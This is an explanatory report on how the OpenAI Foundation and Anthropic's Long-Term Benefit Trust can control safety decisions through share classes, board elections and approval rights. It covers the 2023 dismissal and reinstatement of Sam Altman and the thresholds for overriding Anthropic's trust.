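# Safety control through ownership: the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

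## How an owner can control a company's safety decisions

OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), each have a mission-holding owner, a body that holds shares or votes in a company to protect a stated public purpose. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, this owner is the OpenAI Foundation ("the Foundation"), a nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group, the company that runs the business. At Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, it is the Long-Term Benefit Trust ("the trust"), a small body of trustees who elect most of the company's directors and have no financial interest in it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped design the trust, explains why Anthropic's founders wanted it. The founders expected AI to become immensely powerful, saw that few laws yet constrained the companies building it, and wanted a legal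 structure that would commit their company to safety while still letting investors profit.

Suppose one of these companies has trained a new model. The chief executive wants to release it, which would bring in billions of dollars, but the owner responsible for the company's mission doubts that it is safe. The owner might withhold an approval the company needs, replace the directors who oversee the chief executive, go to court, or only object. Its shares and contracts determine which of these it can do.

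### Shares and share classes

An ordinary share gives its holder a claim on the company's profits and value, and a vote on matters that go to stockholders, most importantly the election of directors. In the simplest kind of company, an investor with a quarter of the shares has a quarter of both. Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI Group and Anthropic, lets a company separate the two. Under the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter, a corporation may issue several classes of stock with full, limited or no voting powers. It sets the terms in its certificate of incorporation, or under authority the certificate grants. The certificate, often called the charter, is the founding document that also states the company's purposes. Technology founders have used this freedom for years. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 151*, a teaching text on Delaware corporate law, cites Facebook and Google,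 where founders received shares with ten votes each while the public bought shares with one vote or none.

Anthropic has taken the separation much further. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed in October 2026 in order to sell shares to the public, describes five classes:

- Class A, the stock on offer to the public, has economic rights and one vote per share.
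- Class N, which strategic business partners mainly hold, has the same economic rights and no votes except where the law requires them.
- Class T, which belongs to the trust, elects and removes a majority of the directors and has no economic rights.
- Class F is a single share designed for a company of the seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors, and no economic rights.
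- Class E, designed for other employees, votes on a few limited matters and has no economic rights.

An owner's economic stake (its share of the company's value and profits) is a poor guide to its control rights (its legal powers over the company's decisions). Anthropic's trust elects most of the board despite having no economic stake. A holder of Class N stock could have billions of dollars in Anthropic and no vote on who runs it.

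### From stockholder to release decision

Even a stockholder with every vote does not run the company. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter gives the board of directors the power to manage a corporation unless the law or the certificate provides otherwise, and Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141* calls this rule perhaps the most important in corporate law. Stockholders elect the directors, who usually choose the chief executive, who runs the company through its managers and staff. Those managers and staff normally decide whether to release a model, unless the board has reserved that decision for itself.

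Electing directors is an indirect form of control. To stop a release that Anthropic's board favored, the trust would have to replace some of the directors it had elected, and the new majority would then have to overrule or dismiss the chief executive. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* also concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive and works through board seats. Under Delaware law, however, when a class of stock elects certain directors, only that class can vote to remove them without cause, so other stockholders cannot vote out the trust's choices simply because they dislike them.

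Once in office, however, the new directors would owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders as a whole, and they would have to reach their own judgment about the model rather than follow the trust's instructions. An owner therefore elects directors whose judgment it trusts, some time before it knows which decisions they will face.

An approval right works more directly, because the company may not act until the holder agrees. Investors have long bargained for consent rights, which let them block listed corporate acts by withholding approval. These rights usually cover mergers, new share issues and charter changes. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms typically take board seats in a startup together with preferred shares, whose holders can often veto certain major corporate actions. The Delaware Code provides one such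 right by default, since a charter amendment that would adversely change the special rights of one class of stock needs that class's own vote. At OpenAI, a similar power covers product decisions, since the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require safeguards up to and including a halt to a model's release.

The two kinds of right complement each other. An approval right lets an owner stop a release on the day it is due, but it doesn't let the owner make the company hire more safety researchers or train its next model more cautiously. An owner can do all of this through a board majority, but that is slow in an emergency. It is also drastic, because replacing directors over a single model calls the company's whole leadership into question.

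### Duties, and who can enforce them

The people at each link of this chain are fiduciaries because they hold power for someone else's benefit. Their fiduciary duty is to use that power loyally and with care. In an ordinary corporation, directors owe this duty to the company and its stockholders, and if they breach it, a stockholder may sue on the company's behalf in a derivative suit. A director of such a company who gives up billions in revenue to protect the public has to explain how stockholders benefit.

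OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), a form of for-profit company that eases this difficulty. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's named benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

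The PBC statute gives directors wide discretion in striking that balance, so it permits caution but does little to compel it. A decision satisfies their duties if they were informed and disinterested and if a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it. A board that withheld a model because it doubted the model's safety would therefore have a strong defense against angry investors. It would have much the same defense against worried investors if it released the model after honestly weighing the risks.

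The law also limits who can enforce the public benefit provisions. Directors owe no duty under them to the people who might suffer harm, so those people cannot sue under them. Only stockholders can, and they must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is the lesser of 2% or $2 million worth. According to Open Casebook, stockholders in ordinary corporations face no such minimum for a derivative suit. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* gives an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion for Anthropic's stock-market listing. At that valuation, stockholders would need about $30 billion in shares to sue while Anthropic was private, but only $2 million worth after it listed, which a moderately wealthy individual could own.

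The Foundation easily meets the ownership threshold for bringing a balancing suit, since it owned 26% of OpenAI Group when the company took its present form in October 2025. The trust has a single Class T share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so on a plain reading of the statute it could not bring such a suit unless other stockholders joined it. It can instead replace directors who neglect the mission.

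The owners have duties of their own, and different people enforce them. The Foundation is a charitable nonprofit, a corporation without stockholders that must devote its assets to a charitable purpose. In Delaware, where the Foundation is incorporated, and California, where it operates, the state attorney general enforces that purpose on the public's behalf, and members of the public generally cannot sue to enforce it themselves. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, counts 20 concessions that the two attorneys general obtained before they let the restructuring proceed. The coalition considers the most important concession to be the requirement that OpenAI Group's directors consider only the mission on safety and security matters. PBC law would otherwise require them to also weigh stockholders' financial interests.

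Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim rather than particular beneficiaries. In most trusts, the beneficiaries can take a negligent trustee to court. Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020) upholds a purpose trust even though no identifiable person benefits, so someone else has to hold the trustees to their task. Under Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2019), the trust's terms appoint that person or, if they don't, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, does. Delaware amended the statute in 2025, and the Delaware Code now lists such enforcers among fiduciaries when they act in a fiduciary capacity.

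According to Morley and colleagues, the trust agreement gives the power to enforce it to Anthropic itself and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. They mention no public official. So the company that the trustees oversee can sue them, and so can investors whose interests the trustees may have to override. These parties have strong reason to sue if the trustees are reckless with the company's value, but much less if the trustees are too passive about safety. By contrast, at least two public officials could hold a passive OpenAI Foundation to account.

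### The two owners compared

OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the Foundation's position at the October 2025 closing. Anthropic's registration statement and the account by Morley and colleagues describe the trust's position.

| | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Economic stake | 26% of OpenAI Group at the October 2025 closing, plus a warrant for more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years | None |
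| Source of votes | Special voting rights that appoint, and can replace, all of OpenAI Group's directors | Class T stock, which elects and removes a majority of Anthropic's directors |
| Direct safety powers | The SSC can require safeguards, including a halt to a release | Advance notice of certain major company actions; no approval right over releases in Morley and colleagues' account |
| Who chooses the owner's own members | Apparently the sitting directors | The sitting trustees, after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive |

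The OpenAI Foundation's directors apparently choose their own new members. OpenAI's published account names no outside body that elects them, and the Foundation itself announced its recent appointment of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Anthropic chose the first trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. If both bodies now choose their own new members, the character of each depends heavily on its early members.

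### Four conditions for changing a decision

An owner of either kind can change what happens to a model whose safety is in doubt only if it has a legal right that covers the decision, gets the information in time, and is willing to accept the resulting losses, and only if managers and staff comply. If any of these conditions fails, the company's management still makes the decision.

Whether the legal right is direct or indirect, its wording affects which decisions the owner can control. A right to halt a "release" may not cover a model that the company uses only internally, and a right to elect directors gives no control over a decision that never comes before the board. The right also has to last, and under the trust's 2023 design, a large enough majority of stockholders could rewrite the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

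It is harder for an owner to get information than to get the right to control safety decisions, because nearly all of the information comes from the people the owner is supposed to check. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, so a board can meet its legal duty while knowing only what management chose to tell it. Anthropic's trustees may request any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose, but the company may refuse in order to protect customers' confidences or avoid a plainly disproportionate effort. A right to request information is also most useful to someone who already suspects a problem. Approval rights have an advantage because the company must come to the holder before it acts, and the holder can refuse to decide until it has seen the test results.

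An owner's economic stake has the most effect on its willingness to bear the cost of a safety decision. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the Foundation's holdings at the end of 2025 at about $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, and its grants that year at about $41 million. A delay that took 1% off OpenAI Group's value would cost the Foundation about $1.4 billion on its equity alone, more than thirty times its 2025 grants. Its directors could reasonably think that the money would do more good than the delay.

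Anthropic's trustees hold shares without economic rights so that they face no such loss. But they still care about commercial success. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's founders believe that the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. A trustee who shares that belief will hesitate before a costly delay, even with nothing personal at stake, for fear that a less careful competitor will gain ground.

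Compliance is easy to overlook because the law presumes it. A board can dismiss a chief executive by majority vote, but it cannot make employees stay. In November 2023 the nonprofit board that then controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within three days, as Fan and Nguyen recount, nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman was chief executive again on November 22. Of the directors in office when he was dismissed, only Adam D'Angelo had a seat on the new board.

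## OpenAI under full nonprofit control, 2015 to 2024

The board that dismissed Altman had that power because OpenAI began as a charity. In December 2015, OpenAI introduced itself as a nonprofit research company that would develop AI to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). Altman and Elon Musk were its co-chairs. They and the other funders had committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

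Progress depended on far more computing power than the founders had planned for, and OpenAI claims it received only about $130 million of the pledge, according to *Non-profit motives*, an article in The Economist. Musk left the board in February 2018. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Altman later testified that Musk had sought more control over OpenAI and had repeatedly tried to have Tesla absorb it. Altman was defending himself against a lawsuit by Musk, but his account fits the structure OpenAI chose next, which let it take investors' money without giving them control.

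### The capped-profit company

In March 2019 the nonprofit created OpenAI LP, a for-profit limited partnership that took on most of the staff. In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business and the limited partners supply money. The nonprofit wholly owned a small company that acted as OpenAI LP's general partner and also managed OpenAI LLC, the subsidiary in which Microsoft held its stake (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, 2024). The nonprofit's directors therefore controlled the whole group, however much the investors had put in.

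Investors and employees could earn a return only up to a cap, which OpenAI negotiated with each of them in advance. OpenAI set the cap for first-round investors at 100 times their investment and expected to offer lower multiples later (OpenAI, 2019). Anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. For example, a first-round investor that put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If its share of the profits came to $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $500 million.

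The nonprofit had full control, but its economic stake would pay off only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history. OpenAI later loosened its cap on returns with a rule that would raise it by 20% a year from 2025, doubling it in about four years. The company abandoned capped returns in its October 2025 restructuring.

OpenAI warned investors, in a large purple box at the top of their paperwork, that the partnership's duty to the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit, and that it might never make one. The operating agreement of OpenAI LLC advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation," as Aprill and colleagues note. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), an investor agreement signed seven months before Altman's dismissal, carried much the same warning on its first page. Only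 a minority of OpenAI's directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions in which investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

Microsoft accepted these terms. Fortune (2019) reported that it became OpenAI's preferred partner for commercializing any technology short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), and Aprill and colleagues put its holding at 49% of OpenAI LLC. In return, it received licenses to OpenAI's technology and a capped share of profits, but no seat on the board. The licenses did not cover AGI. VentureBeat reported days before the dismissal that the nonprofit's six directors would decide when OpenAI had reached it. A majority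 of them could therefore have denied OpenAI's largest investor a license to its most valuable product.

However, Microsoft had another kind of influence, because it supplied much of OpenAI's computing power and could afford to hire OpenAI's entire staff.

### The dismissal of November 2023

Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Georgetown University researcher Helen Toner. These three were only half the board, so they needed Sutskever's vote to remove Altman. Sutskever later testified that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. At the board's request, he had compiled evidence against Altman in a document that was 52 pages long, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent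 a year gathering proof* (2026).

On Friday, November 17, the four directors announced that Altman would leave both his job and the board. Their statement (OpenAI, 2023) described the nonprofit as the body governing all of OpenAI's activities. The only reason they gave was that Altman's lack of consistent candor had hindered the board's work, and they offered no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as the board's chairman but asked him to stay on as president. He quit the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) noted reports that three more people had left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

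By Saturday, sources were telling reporters that the board, under pressure from investors and employees, wanted Altman and Brockman back. At some point after the dismissal, the remaining directors met with Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he was "not excited" about the idea. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

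On Monday, November 20, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research lab there. The same day, about 96% of OpenAI's employees signed the letter threatening to follow them. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. They also called the directors incapable of overseeing OpenAI and demanded two new lead independent directors, suggesting Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, as one. Fan and Nguyen record that the signatories included Murati, whom the board had chosen three days earlier to replace Altman.

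Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return under a new board of Taylor as chair, the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats, and Altman and Brockman did not immediately regain theirs. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman formally resumed his post on November 29. Microsoft also gained a non-voting observer on the board. In OpenAI's announcement that day, Altman told employees that the company had not lost any of them.

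### What the directors knew

In December 2023 the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI released in March 2024, WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, and that the board's public statement accurately described its reasons. Concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development had not driven the decision. The firm also found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It found that the directors had acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond, and that they had not expected to destabilize the company.

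Taylor and Summers, who owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, oversaw the review. OpenAI published only a summary, as OODA Loop (2024) reported, so outsiders cannot check the findings against the evidence. Still, some findings favor the old board, and Taylor told reporters that its members had acted in good faith. After the review, the new board declared its full confidence in Altman, returned him to the board, and elected three other directors, including Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

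More evidence came out under oath in 2026, when Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose went to trial. McCauley testified that the nonprofit structure relied on management to keep the board informed, and that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." Toner described a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause. Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board had earlier voiced extreme concern that OpenAI was releasing ChatGPT without communicating with it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

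This testimony calls for some caution because Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, and Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that cost them their seats. Altman denied being dishonest. But Sutskever confirmed that he had accused Altman in 2023 of a "consistent pattern of lying," and he had no obvious interest in harming OpenAI, since his stake in it was worth about $7 billion when he testified. Murati also said that Altman had at times deceived her and others.

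WilmerHale's finding that safety concerns did not drive the decision is compatible with the former directors' account. They complained that they could not rely on what management told them, and did not claim to have found a dangerous product. A board that cannot rely on what management tells it cannot tell whether a product is dangerous. Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released one model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Assuming that the allegation was true, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom the lawyers paid as an expert witness on nonprofits, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

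### Why the board could not make its decision last

The board clearly met the first of the four conditions for an owner to change a decision. It had the legal right to dismiss Altman and used it, and the dismissal took effect the same day. No investor had a vote that could block the dismissal. Confino (2023) observed that Microsoft could not tell OpenAI what to do despite having invested billions of dollars in it.

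The board had much poorer information. It acted partly because it distrusted what management told it, and it had to rely on Sutskever, an insider, to assemble the case. It also misjudged how others would react. Sutskever testified that he avoided the internet for most of that weekend and did not know at first that Microsoft was planning to hire OpenAI's staff.

The directors were willing to accept a financial loss, at least at first. The outside directors held no equity, and they dismissed Altman while OpenAI was seeking a valuation of up to $90 billion in a sale of existing shares. By Monday, however, nearly all the staff might leave for Microsoft and go on building the same technology there without nonprofit control, while the board would control a company with hardly any employees. A director who cared only about the mission could reasonably have decided to give way. Sutskever said he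 signed a letter supporting Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed.

Compliance was the condition that failed most plainly. The staff refused to work for the leadership the board had chosen, and even the board's first interim chief executive joined them.

This failure has two possible explanations. One is that control through ownership fails whenever a company's staff and capital can leave. OpenAI's value came largely from its researchers and from computing power supplied by Microsoft, and the board could not make either stay. Aprill and colleagues write that Altman seemed to have amassed so much power within the company and Silicon Valley that he, rather than the board, was in charge. They also give the staff letter little weight as a judgment on the mission, because its signatories stood to profit from OpenAI's high valuation. If this explanation is right, the directors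 would have lost even with a flawless case. The owner of any other AI company might also lose if the company's employees hold valuable shares and a rich competitor is ready to hire them.

The other reading is that this particular board explained itself badly and prepared too little. Murati's testimony strongly supports this reading. She knew of the dismissal in advance and shared many of the directors' complaints about Altman, yet she wanted him to remain. She pressed the directors for a fuller justification because she feared the company would fall apart. If they could not persuade her, they had little chance of persuading hundreds of employees who had seen only a brief public statement. The board had a 52-page document but gave the public no examples from it. It also had no chief executive in place who was committed to the change, and no understanding with Microsoft about what would happen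 next.

Better preparation would probably have won the board more time and perhaps Murati's support. It might not have changed the outcome, because Microsoft would still have had the money to hire OpenAI's staff, and the staff would still have had shares to protect. The directors could have reduced that risk by talking to Microsoft beforehand, but doing so would have alerted a company with billions of dollars at stake in keeping OpenAI stable.

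The nonprofit's legal rights still had value after the defeat. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*, published the following year, quotes a lawyer who had advised on another AI company's fundraising as saying that OpenAI would be worth significantly more to investors without the charity's control. Investors would have had little reason to pay more to remove that control if they thought the board could never use it again.

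### The first safety committee

The new board responded by adopting stricter conflict-of-interest rules and setting up an anonymous whistleblower hotline, which let employees report problems without going through the chief executive. But Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that she worried the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced.

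On May 28, 2024, days after news emerged that OpenAI had disbanded its Superalignment team, the board created the Safety and Security Committee. The Superalignment team had worked on keeping highly capable AI under human control. The new committee had a different job, which was to advise the full board on critical safety and security decisions, starting with a 90-day review of the company's safeguards (OpenAI, 2024). *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) nonetheless described it as a new team, led by Altman, with the same charge as the one he had dismantled.

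The committee had little independence from management. Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman led it, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI forms safety and security committee to oversee AI projects* (2024) reports that it had nine members. The other five were senior OpenAI staff, including the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security. Six of the nine therefore worked for the company whose decisions they were reviewing, and five of those six ultimately reported to Altman. The staff members had technical knowledge that the outside directors lacked, but a committee with this membership did little to address McCauley's complaint that the board depended on management for information.

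After its 90-day review, the committee recommended independent governance for safety, and the board agreed. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), dated September 16, announced a smaller committee of outside directors, chaired by Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and the retired general Paul Nakasone. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reported that Altman had left the committee. The staff members also left.

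The committee also gained the power, together with the full board, to delay a model's release until OpenAI had addressed safety concerns. The directors of 2023 had not used this power, which now let the nonprofit object to a single product without removing the chief executive. The company's leadership would still brief the committee on safety evaluations, but the committee would also meet regularly with the safety and security teams. Altman remained on the full board.

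## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, 2021 to 2025

Anthropic's seven co-founders had all worked at OpenAI and left in 2021, well before its board dismissed Altman. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had written most of OpenAI's charter, the policy statement that commits it to developing powerful AI safely. TIME's May 2024 article *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that the founders' experience at OpenAI made them want to do things differently. In the days after Altman's dismissal, Anthropic's investors and clients kept asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it could not.

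### Why the founders wanted an owner without a financial interest

The founders set Anthropic up as a public benefit corporation. Its 2021 certificate of incorporation defined its public benefit as developing advanced AI for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Willison (2026) notes that the later versions, up to 2024, refer to humanity's long-term benefit instead.

The PBC form does not change who elects the directors. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it noted that companies also often pay directors in shares. It added that the general public, unlike customers or suppliers, has no contract with the company that it could use to demand better terms. Israel told TIME that the PBC form gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate".

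He also said the founders worried most about deciding when to launch a model. A company earns more if it launches the best model early, but its safety researchers become more confident in a model the longer they test it. Directors who answer only to investors will give more weight to the earnings lost by waiting than to the benefit of more testing. The founders therefore wanted a stockholder that would elect directors and gain nothing from an early launch.

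Anthropic expected the trustees to concentrate on extreme events and not to intervene in daily business or ordinary commercial strategy. They might, for example, ensure that the company's leaders had reason to test future models for catastrophic risks and to protect them against theft by foreign governments. This division is hard to apply to a model launch, because a launch is an ordinary commercial decision unless the model turns out to be dangerous.

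An early version of the trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, appeared in the 2021 documents for Anthropic's first large funding round, the Series A. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023. Anthropic used the time before then to look for weaknesses in the legal structure and choose candidates, and the committee became the trust.

### The 2023 design

Anthropic organized the trust as a purpose trust under Delaware law and gave it the same purpose as the company. The trustees must therefore make sure that Anthropic strikes the balance that public benefit corporation law requires of its directors. It would be hard to defend a trustee who treated investors' losses as irrelevant.

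Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviews:

- Neil Buddy Shah, chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chaired the trust
- Kanika Bahl, chief executive of the development nonprofit Evidence Action
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems safe
- Jason Matheny, chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute
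- Zach Robinson, interim chief executive of Effective Ventures US, a charity

None of the trustees could have a financial interest in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and elect their successors and colleagues. Morley and colleagues say the terms are short so that the trustees reassess one another often. A trustee who displeases the other four can lose the seat within a year, and investors have no vote. The trust also has an administrative trustee, a Delaware institution whose narrow duties keep the trust under Delaware law.

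The trust's power comes from Class T stock, which Anthropic created by amending its certificate at the close of its Series C funding round in 2023. The *Anthropic Report* (2024), from the data vendor Notice.co, lists 1,000 Class T shares and about 760 million other common shares. The small number of Class T shares did not reduce the trust's power over its board seats, because the certificate reserved those seats for Class T and let no other class vote on them. According to Morley and colleagues, the shares still carried a very small financial claim in 2023.

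In the same amendment, Anthropic created a board seat for a director elected by investors in its Series C and later rounds, so that they would be directly represented on the board as the trust's power grew.

### A majority by stages

The trust could at first elect one member of Anthropic's five-seat board, then two, then three. Anthropic said it phased in this power because it wanted time to correct an experimental structure, and because it thought a young company works best with few people to consult but needs more checks as it matures and has larger effects on society.

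Either time or the company's fundraising could trigger each stage. A reader's comment on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 AI Lab Watch post, quotes the definition of the final date. The trust would gain its third seat on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion in total, whichever came first.

Fundraising brought the trust's majority forward by two and a half years. The trust gained the right to its third seat in November 2024, so the board must have made its determination around March 2024, the month in which Amazon invested a further $2.75 billion. By investing, the largest investors brought forward the date when investors would lose the right to elect most of the board.

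### The seats the trust filled

The trust used its rights much more slowly than it acquired them.

| Date | Board seats the trust could fill | Directors it had elected |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1 of 5 | None |
| May 2024 | 1 of 5 | Jay Kreps |
| July 2024 | 2 of 5 | Kreps |
| November 2024 | 3 of 5 | Kreps |
| May 2025 | 3 of 5 | Kreps and Reed Hastings |
| December 2025 | 3 of 5 | Kreps and Hastings |

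The trust had planned to elect its first director in September 2023, according to AI Lab Watch. Anthropic announced the election of Kreps, co-founder and chief executive of the data company Confluent, in May 2024, about eight months late. A second seat became available to the trust that July, but the trust took another ten months to fill it. A third had been available for 13 months by the end of 2025, and the trust made its next appointments only in 2026. So for more than a year the trust was entitled to elect a majority of Anthropic's board but had not done so.

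The departure of two trustees may explain some of the delay. Matheny left in December 2023. Christiano, who has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, resigned before taking a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute in April 2024. That left three of the five founding trustees to choose both new trustees and new directors. In comments added to the AI Lab Watch post, its author called the unfilled places "pretty concerning". The trustees may also have struggled to find people who were qualified, free of conflicts and willing to serve, or may have seen no urgent need to outvote a management they trusted. Without a public explanation, outsiders cannot tell which of these reasons apply.

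The trust chose Hastings and Kreps, who both knew how to run a technology company but had not made careers in AI safety. Hastings co-founded Netflix, led it for more than 25 years and had served on the boards of Facebook, Microsoft and Bloomberg. In Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025), Shah cited his leadership experience, philanthropy and commitment to addressing AI's challenges for society. Hastings had recently given Bowdoin College $50 million for research on AI and humanity. He and Kreps could question a chief executive with authority, but they would probably have needed specialists to judge whether a particular model was dangerous.

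### Advance notice of major actions

Class T stock also entitled the trust to advance notice of actions that could significantly alter the corporation or its business. Under one such right, which took effect in July 2024, Anthropic had to give the trust five calendar days to intervene before selling or transferring stock with at least half of the total voting power, according to AI Lab Watch's summary of the certificate. AI Lab Watch would have preferred a threshold of 2%, because control of a company can change through a series of smaller sales, but acknowledged not knowing what drawbacks such a rule would have.

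loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous reading of the certificate as it stood in October 2026, adds that Anthropic must also notify the trust before it transfers a sufficiently capable model. That would be useful if, for instance, a buyer wanted Anthropic's technology without the company and its trust.

A right to notice, unlike a consent right, lets Anthropic proceed when the notice period ends, so the trustees would have only five days to stop a sale through the directors they had elected. When this right took effect in July 2024, the trust had elected one of the five directors. Even united and determined trustees could then have done little after receiving notice except object to the sale publicly.

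### Who could override the trustees

The design also gave stockholders a way to overrule the trust. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make important changes to the trust or its rights. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A supermajority of stockholders could also make a change without the trustees' consent.

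Anthropic's announcement did not give the size of that supermajority, but the AI Lab Watch post did in 2024, after its author obtained the certificate from the State of Delaware. The certificate sets a "Transfer Approval Threshold", which stockholders can meet through either separate votes of three groups or one vote of everyone entitled to vote generally. The required percentages rose in November 2025, a year after the trust gained the right to its third seat.

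| Vote | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| *Separate votes, all three required* | | |
| Founders' voting common stock | Majority | 75% |
| Series A preferred stock | Majority | 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75% |
| *Or one combined vote* | | |
| All stock with general voting rights | 75% | 85% |

Neither route to an override counts non-voting preferred stock, so an investor with billions of dollars of it has no say. The combined vote also excludes any votes attached to Class T. Employees' ordinary voting shares count only in the combined vote.

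If Anthropic's founders oppose an override, the separate votes fail and it can pass only through the combined vote. If the founders held 20% of the general votes, for example, all the other stockholders together would hold 80%. That would have been enough to override the trustees before November 2025, but an override has since required 85%, so the founders could protect the trust from a hostile group of investors.

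The trust has much less protection if the founders want to override it. Until November 2025 they needed only simple majorities of their own stock, the Series A stock and the other voting preferred stock. The thresholds for two of these groups then rose to 75%, but enough investors might well vote to override the trust if they expected to profit from a product launch and the company's leaders urged them to do it.

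In that situation the Series A investors could be an important check. Every other group's threshold rose, but theirs fell slightly, from a majority to exactly half. They paid about $125 million for their stock in 2021, so investors who had put in a little over $62 million could block the separate votes. They included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on AI risk. He and others who invested for similar reasons might refuse to overrule the trustees on a safety question, though they could sell their shares to someone willing to do so.

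### The certificate, the stock and the trust agreement

These percentages are not enough to determine what stockholders can do to the trust, because changing the certificate, converting the Class T stock and changing the trust agreement are separate legal acts.

To amend the parts of the certificate that establish Class T's rights, stockholders must reach the Transfer Approval Threshold and at least 75% of the board must approve, which means four directors on a full board of five. Once the trust had elected three directors, the other two could not approve an amendment without at least two of them. This protection depended on the trust filling its seats. From November 2024 to May 2025, when Kreps was its only director, the other four members of a full board could have approved an amendment without him. After Hastings joined, the other three would have needed either him or Kreps. Delaware also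 requires a class of stock to approve adverse changes to its special rights, which probably gave the trust a further veto.

Converting Class T into ordinary common stock would end its power to elect directors. The certificate requires both the trust's agreement and the stockholder supermajority for a conversion. The AI Lab Watch post read the 2024 text this way. On that reading, only the trust could give up its Class T stock, and Anthropic could not disempower the trust while it held that stock, so the certificate contained no override. The post called this result odd enough to suggest a misunderstanding. loops came to the same conclusion about the 2026 text and inferred that any power to dismantle the trust must be in the trust agreement.

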